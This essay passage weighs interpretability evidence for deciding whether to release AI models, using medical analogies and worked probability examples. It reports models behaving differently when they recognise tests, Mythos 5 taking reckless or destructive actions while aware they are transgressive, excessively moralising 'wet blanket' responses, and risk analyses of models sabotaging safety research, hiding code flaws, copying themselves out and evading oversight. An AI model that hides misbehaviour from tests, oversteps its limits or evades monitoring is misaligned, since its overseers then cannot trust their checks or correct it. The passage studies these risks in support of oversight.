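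Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of proving bounds on the accuracy of 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, closer to the network's real accuracy. A false explanation leads to a weak bound rather than a false one, because the computer checks every step against the actual weights. The tightness of the bound can therefore be used to grade the explanation.

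The main obstacle is the small effects that an explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation gives the right answer a 10-point lead over its nearest rival but ignores 20 small effects, each of which could shift that lead by 0.6 points in either direction.

```
worst case:      20 × 0.6   = 12 points    (more than the lead of 10)
typical total:   √20 × 0.6  ≈ 2.7 points   (if the directions are random)
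```

A proof can't guarantee the answer, because it has to allow for the worst case, in which all 20 effects point the wrong way. Yet if the directions were as random as coin tosses, the effects would cancel the lead in only about one in 50,000 cases. In a large network, thousands of such effects build up from layer to layer, and the guarantee soon becomes useless.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in California, is trying to replace the worst case with a reasoned estimate. Its researchers start by assuming that such effects are unrelated, and revise the estimate whenever they find a reason to think otherwise. They hope to calculate a model's average behaviour from its weights, including how often it would do something so rare that ordinary testing would probably miss it. A tester who runs a model 65,536 times has only about a 6% chance of seeing something that happens once in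 a million runs.

In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Center compared ways to estimate the probability of such rare outputs in small language models. Some methods searched for inputs that made the output likely, then corrected the estimate for the search. Others calculated the probability from the pattern of the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. Both kinds did better than plain sampling, but the search methods did best. The methods that don't search are closer to the Center's aim because they don't need to find an example of the rare output.

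A good bound or estimate would guide action more directly than any of the other evidence, because it is expressed as a failure rate. But it applies only to a precisely defined set of inputs and kind of failure. Nobody has defined flattery, or the messages that patients will write to a medical service, as precisely as mathematicians can define "the largest number in a list".

### Standards for an explanation

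In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose general standards for interpretability in place of particular tests. They argue that falsifiable, reproducible and predictive explanations could become a way of evaluating models, alongside tests of behaviour. An explanation is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong, reproducible if other runs and slightly different inputs lead to the same mechanism, and predictive if it shows in advance where the model is likely to fail.

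Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and must choose the masculine or feminine form of "doctor". Suppose all the doctors in the training data are men, and one neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be harmless. Both explanations fit every sentence like those in the training data, and researchers could reproduce either. To choose between them, researchers need a sentence where the explanations predict different results, such as one about a female doctor.

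Lee and colleagues judge that no common family of methods yet meets all three standards.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Networks built to use concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These verdicts are rather sweeping, because a method can support both good and bad claims. Gurnee and colleagues relied partly on attention patterns to make a falsifiable prediction that "@@" would disrupt a model's line breaks. The standards are more useful for judging a particular explanation than for ranking methods.

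Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi offer a longer list in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). They draw on several traditions in the philosophy of science to collect "explanatory virtues", qualities that make one explanation better than another. These include accuracy, precision, simplicity, the ability to unify different facts, and fruitfulness in suggesting new research. Another, from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary, which means that changing the explanation's details would stop it from working. Kipling's story of the leopard is easy to vary, since he could have replaced almost any detail and still ended with a spotted leopard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think compact proofs are promising because several of these virtues in an explanation lead to a better proof. An accurate and precise explanation gives a tighter bound, and a simple one gives a shorter proof.

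The virtues can conflict. Adding the small effects that an explanation left out would make it more accurate but less simple, and the list gives no rule for weighing accuracy against simplicity. An explanation can also have most of the virtues and still describe the wrong mechanism. A companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), therefore distinguishes explanations that only match the model's outputs from "explanatorily faithful" ones, whose intermediate steps also match the model's activations. The counting and nesting rules for brackets both gave the right outputs on all the training strings, so comparing outputs on those strings could not distinguish between them.

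### Does any of this avoid prediction?

Almost all of this evidence involves predictions in Douglas's broad sense. The agent that renamed Gemma's parameters predicted the effect of a change. An auditor who names a planted flaw predicts a fact that someone else already knows, as a historian does when predicting what a closed file will show. A team that tries its method on a proxy task predicts that the method will work on new examples.

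Agreement between methods comes closest to being support that doesn't depend on prediction. Researchers may already have two bodies of evidence that support the same account, and if neither was used to build it, nobody needs to have predicted anything. But the support is strongest when researchers use one method to work out what to expect from another, as when the descriptions of Claude's activations led them to check the training data.

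A proved bound on a model's behaviour is itself a forecast, and it is certain if its assumptions hold. An explanation of how the model works helps researchers calculate this forecast instead of guessing it from past behaviour. If such proofs worked for large models, the gap between explaining a model and forecasting its behaviour would be much smaller.

Biderman and colleagues regard the abilities to predict and to intervene as necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding, since someone could predict by fitting a curve to past results without knowing what drives them. They are writing about how training produces a model's behaviour, but the point applies equally to finished models. It also suggests why these substitutes can be more useful than a successful forecast for understanding a model. The flattery team might correctly forecast how often its model will flatter patients by fitting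 a curve, but without some grasp of the mechanism it would find it harder to predict what happens when it disables one component. The developer still needs to know the rate of flattery, which depends partly on what patients say.

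## When an explanation is enough to act on

A developer can sometimes act without knowing how often a model flatters its users. Evidence of any kind matters to a decision if it could move a probability across the point where a different action becomes best. In 1980 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this rule into advice for doctors. A doctor has no reason to order a test if the disease is so unlikely that they would withhold treatment even after a positive result, or so likely that they would treat it even after a negative one. An explanation that doesn't predict any behaviour can therefore justify a decision if it moves the relevant probability across the point where the best action changes.

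### A check before release

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden flaw, and that releasing a flawed model would do 20 times as much damage as holding a model back. Releasing the model is better only if the chance of a flaw is below 1 in 20, or 5%. At 10%, the developer should hold it back.

An interpretability team now offers to check the model's internals. Its check catches 60% of flawed models but raises a false alarm for 5% of sound ones. Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 have the flaw.

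| | Flawed models | Sound models | Chance of a flaw after this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 60 | 45 | 60 / 105 = 57% |
| **Clean result** | 40 | 855 | 40 / 895 = 4.5% |

A clean result lowers the chance of a flaw to just below 5%, so the developer can release the model. The check is worth doing even though it doesn't predict how the model will answer anyone.

Suppose the check actually catches only 30% of flaws. A clean result then leaves 70 flawed models among 925, or 7.6%, and the developer should still hold the model back. A developer who believed the check caught 60% would release it. With these numbers, the check has to catch at least 55% of flaws before a clean result can justify a release. The developer therefore needs to know the check's error rates, even if nobody tries to forecast the model's behaviour.

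Audits with planted flaws can be used to estimate how often the check catches flaws, but a precise estimate takes many models. If the check catches 12 of 20 planted flaws, its true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. Even if it catches 120 of 200, the range is about 53% to 67%, so a rate just below 55% is still plausible. These ranges apply to real flaws only if real flaws are as easy to catch as planted ones.

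The decision also depends on the starting estimate. If the developer had started from 12% instead of 10%, a clean result would have left a 5.4% chance of a flaw. Starting from 40% would have left a 22% chance. Either would have been too high to permit release. Nobody has a reliable way to choose the starting figure for an advanced model, so a sensible developer would work out how high it could go before the decision changed, which here is about 11%.

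### Heart drugs that did what they were supposed to do

Doctors have long had to decide how far to trust an explanation of how a treatment works. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s most cardiologists thought that an extra beat could set off a fatal rhythm. If they were right, drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives, and many doctors prescribed them for this reason.

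The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. The researchers first gave each patient a drug and checked whether it suppressed the extra beats. If it did, they randomly assigned the patient to continue with the drug or take a placebo. The table shows the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
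| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from an abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, in April 1989. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in every patient who entered the comparison, but patients who kept taking them died more than twice as often as those who did not. The drugs probably caused fatal rhythms of their own, especially when part of the heart was short of blood.

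The cardiologists were right that extra beats were a sign of danger and that the drugs suppressed them. But their explanation left out other effects of the drugs, and they had no evidence from patients that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. A team that disables a circuit and sees less flattery in recorded conversations is in about the same position as the cardiologists were before the trial. It has shown that the intervention does what it was designed to do in familiar conditions.

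CAST doesn't show that the drugs are always harmful. Doctors still prescribe flecainide for some rhythm disorders in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy. The drug's effect depends on the condition of the heart, which is another reason knowing one mechanism was not enough to act on.

### Ethylene oxide and cancer

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, gives mechanisms a formal role in classifying substances by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Normally it places a substance in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", because studies of people provide sufficient evidence. When those studies fall short, IARC can still place the substance in Group 1 if there is sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals and strong evidence from exposed people that it has key characteristics of a carcinogen, such as damaging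 DNA.

In 1994 IARC used an earlier version of this rule to place ethylene oxide in Group 1. Hospitals and manufacturers use this gas to sterilise medical equipment. Some studies had found more cancers of the blood and lymphatic system among exposed workers, but the numbers were small and the agency judged the human evidence to be limited. The evidence about how the gas acts was much stronger. It causes tumours in rats and mice, it reacts directly with DNA, and exposed workers had more damaged chromosomes in their white blood cells. Ten years later, the human evidence was still inconclusive. A study of more than 18,000 American workers found no overall excess of cancer deaths, although among men, deaths from lymphoid cancers rose with exposure.

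IARC had better reason to rely on a mechanism here than the cardiologists did. Researchers had observed the early steps in exposed people, whose chromosomes were damaged, and the final step in exposed animals, which developed tumours. The cardiologists had not observed the final step of their mechanism anywhere. The consequences of a mistake also differed, since wrongly suspecting ethylene oxide would make it more expensive to sterilise equipment, while wrongly trusting the heart drugs killed patients.

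A Group 1 classification means only that a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure. To set a safe limit for workers, regulators also need to know how the number of cancers rises with the dose, just as engineers need rates from seismic hazard analysis.

IARC has seldom cleared a substance on any kind of evidence. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, causes bladder tumours in rats. In 1999 the agency accepted that it does so through crystals that form in rat urine, and that this doesn't happen in people, so it moved saccharin from "possibly carcinogenic" to "not classifiable". The explanation removed a reason for suspicion but didn't show that saccharin was harmless. The agency also used to have a category for substances that were "probably not carcinogenic". In several decades it placed only one substance there, caprolactam, a raw material for nylon, and it abolished the category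 in 2019.

### Treatments that nobody could explain

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that to establish that one thing causes another, medical researchers normally have to show both that the two are correlated and that a mechanism connects them. The Russo–Williamson thesis is appealing because either kind of evidence can mislead on its own. A correlation may come from a common cause, as with barometers and storms, and one mechanism may cancel or reverse the effect of another, as in CAST.

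Critics such as Jeremy Howick reply that doctors have rightly adopted many treatments without knowing how they worked. In 1846 William Morton used ether to anaesthetise a surgical patient in Boston. Surgeons soon adopted it because anyone could see that patients no longer felt the knife. Scientists still disagree about how general anaesthetics remove consciousness.

Lithium is a similar case. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed patients with mania. In 1970 Poul Christian Baastrup, Mogens Schou and colleagues published a trial of 84 patients who were already taking lithium to prevent relapses. They secretly switched 39 of them to a placebo. Within five months, 21 of those patients had relapsed, but none of the 45 who stayed on lithium had. Psychiatrists didn't need to know how lithium worked to act on this result, and they still don't fully agree on how it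 works.

Insisting on a known mechanism can also lead to deaths. In the Vienna maternity ward where Ignaz Semmelweis worked, about 18% of mothers died in April 1847. He then made the doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and by June the figure was about 2%. Many doctors rejected his conclusion, partly because it didn't fit any mechanism they accepted.

Defenders of the thesis answer that it requires only evidence that *some* mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. A good randomised trial provides such evidence, because it makes chance and common causes unlikely explanations of the result. This answer accounts for lithium and anaesthesia, but in giving it the defenders concede most of what the critics wanted. If a trial can meet both requirements by itself, a doctor who has one may not need a separate study of the mechanism.

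Knowing the details matters more when people apply a result in new conditions. In the late 1940s, some American heart patients on low-salt diets used lithium chloride as a salt substitute, and several died of poisoning. The kidneys retain more lithium when the body is short of sodium. A doctor who understands this can see that a dose found safe in a trial may be dangerous for someone who has stopped eating salt.

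The flattery team could follow the example of lithium. The model's developer could offer the medical service to a few hundred volunteers, have doctors review the answers, and count how often the model flattered them. That count would be more useful for deciding on a wider release than more work on the circuit. But this approach works only if the failures are common enough to count and mild enough to allow, and if the model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

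### Finding a flaw

Anthropic found in 2025 that it could not rely on that last condition. When its researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Like the check in the release example, a behavioural test catches only some flaws, and it catches fewer if the model recognises the test. The experiment was evidence that Anthropic's tests were catching fewer flaws than their clean results suggested.

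That was useful even though the 8% figure is hard to interpret. It can't be used to predict how often the model will misbehave with users, because the tests put the model in unusual situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The researchers only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so its true rate in those situations could have been higher. It could also have been lower, if the intervention itself caused some of the misbehaviour. In either case, the developer had much less reason to treat 0% as proof of good behaviour.

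An explanation used to find a flaw can be less reliable than one used for other purposes. Police can act on an unreliable informant's tip if they can search the house. Similarly, researchers who follow a doubtful account of a model's internals to a harmful behaviour can confirm the behaviour by running the model without any intervention. If they find nothing, they have lost some time. The main drawback is false alarms, which made up 45 of the 105 alarms in the release example.

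Anthropic has since regularly included this kind of evidence in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, included a wide-ranging alignment assessment. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company examined the model's activations for signs that it recognised a test without mentioning it, then suppressed those signs to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

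The problem persists in later models. Anthropic reports in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. In Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic found significant rates of test awareness that the model did not always put into words. Researchers who only read the model's answers would miss some of this awareness, so they have more reason than before to examine its internals.

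### Choosing a repair

An explanation of a flaw can help a developer choose a repair to try. Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wants. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicates that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while it takes them. If so, a developer should expect more from training that changes what the model does when a goal conflicts with a rule than from adding examples of forbidden actions, which might help if the model didn't recognise the actions as wrong.

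This evidence is enough to decide which repair to test first, but not to assume that the repair will work, because the model's awareness may not affect its choice of action.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the future use of interpretability to medicine in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He imagines something like an MRI scan for AI models, which developers would use the way a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see how the treatment is going. CAST suggests that the second scan could mislead them. The heart patients' recordings looked better after they took the drugs, so a doctor who relied on the recordings would have continued the treatment.

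A second scan of a model can mislead in the same way. Suppose the flattery team trains its model until the components it found are no longer active. The model may have stopped flattering users, or it may have learned to flatter them through other components. Training a model to pass a check makes that check less trustworthy. The team should therefore keep at least one test out of training and judge the repair by the model's answers as well as its activations.

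The answers can also reveal side effects. Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less prone to flattery, usually called sycophancy, than its predecessor. But Anthropic also found a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A medical service would want to know about both changes, and the flattery team couldn't learn about the wet blanket responses from a diagram of the circuit that causes flattery.

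### Ruling flaws out

Releasing a powerful model usually requires some assurance that it doesn't have a dangerous flaw, and checks provide weaker evidence that a model is sound than that it is flawed. In the release example, an alarm was 12 times as likely from a flawed model as from a sound one, but a clean result was only 2.4 times as likely from a sound model as from a flawed one.

Amodei hopes for much better checks. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he bet strongly on a true MRI for AI within five to ten years. He also hoped researchers might find systematic ways to block every trick for getting around a model's safeguards, and to limit the range of errors a model could make. How much a check that detects "most" problems would achieve depends on what "most" means. The next table again assumes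 a 10% starting chance and a 5% false alarm rate.

| Share of flaws the check catches | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7.6% |
| 60% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.12% |

If releasing a flawed model would be 1,000 times as bad as holding back a sound one, the developer should release a model only if the chance of a flaw is below 0.1%. Passing a check that catches 99% of flaws would not quite bring the chance that low. Passing six checks that each catch 60% would be enough if their errors were unrelated. But more than a quarter of sound models would fail at least one of the six, and checks that rely on the same view of a model's internals probably share many of their errors.

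Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that mechanistic explanations will ever provide this kind of assurance. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, they point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp. Shortening it that much means leaving out rare cases, which is often where the risks are. They give two examples of explanations that covered less than they first seemed to:

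- In 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google. When they used a different set of sentences, the pattern disappeared.
- In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind spent months identifying the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task. The components did less well when the team slightly changed the format of the task.

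This is a good argument against using explanations to rule out flaws, but a weaker one against using them to find flaws, because an explanation that misses most rare cases may still lead researchers to one that matters. Hendrycks and Hiscott also wrote that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". The Sonnet 4.5 experiment, later the same year, is a counterexample, but it also partly supports their view. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of tracing circuits, and the researchers who studied Sonnet 4.5 subtracted such a pattern without needing to know how the model detected that it was being tested.

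Hendrycks and Hiscott add that developers can make models safer without understanding their mechanisms, by setting safety objectives and directly measuring whether models meet them. Psychiatrists likewise showed that lithium worked without knowing how. But they could trust the trial's results because the patients didn't know whether they were taking lithium or a placebo. A model that recognises a safety test may skew the results, much as a patient might if he knew which pill he was taking and wanted the trial to succeed.

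### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a detailed attempt to rule out catastrophic misalignment in Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that the company used only internally. It considers whether a model might abuse its access to an organisation's systems, for instance by sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code, or copying itself to computers that nobody monitors. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds and makes separate claims about each.

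| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's assessment | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, identifies another of Anthropic's claims as the most important, namely that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately get round its oversight. Many of the other claims rely on this one. In them, Anthropic reasons that it has not observed a certain kind of misalignment and probably would have if it existed, so it is unlikely to exist.

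This is a legitimate way to reason, and it is how the clean result worked in the release example. Like the 60% figure there, the claim about covert capabilities is an estimate of how many flaws the checks would catch. If it is wrong, most of the clean results become weak evidence at once, and adding more won't help much. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its case. It also acknowledges that test awareness may be more common than it believes, and that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

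Some of the supporting evidence has the same weakness. For example, Anthropic argues that earlier models trained in similar ways showed no severe and pervasive misalignment, but this helps only if the company would have noticed it. The company has also deliberately trained models to be misaligned, and found that their misbehaviour was not subtle. According to the LessWrong summary, it became less confident in this argument after a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Misalignment that arises naturally may also be better hidden than misalignment trained in deliberately.

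METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

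Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, and the company could redact or veto what they wrote. It made no redactions, and they say they changed none of their conclusions during this process. Since they criticised the company's methods directly, there is little reason to think its veto power softened their verdict.

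Their reason for agreeing that the risk was low matters for later decisions. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, a developer doesn't need to show that it wouldn't try to. Developers can also test ability more easily than intentions, provided the model performs as well as it can in the tests. But this reason weakens as models become more capable. The same evidence could justify continuing to use Mythos 5 but barely support releasing its successor.

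Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly if developers build them on an incomplete understanding of a model. This is a particular danger when an explanation is convincing, because a developer may then expect to notice more of the model's flaws. Anthropic's use of internal evidence, by contrast, has been most persuasive when it showed that a reassuring test result deserved less trust.

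*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the problem extends beyond one company. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment tests. Companies also rarely make structured claims about risk that outsiders could verify or refute. Interpretability researchers could make such claims about their own checks. If they published how many flaws each check caught, how those flaws arose, and how often the check raised a false alarm, outsiders could repeat the calculation with their own estimate of the starting risk.
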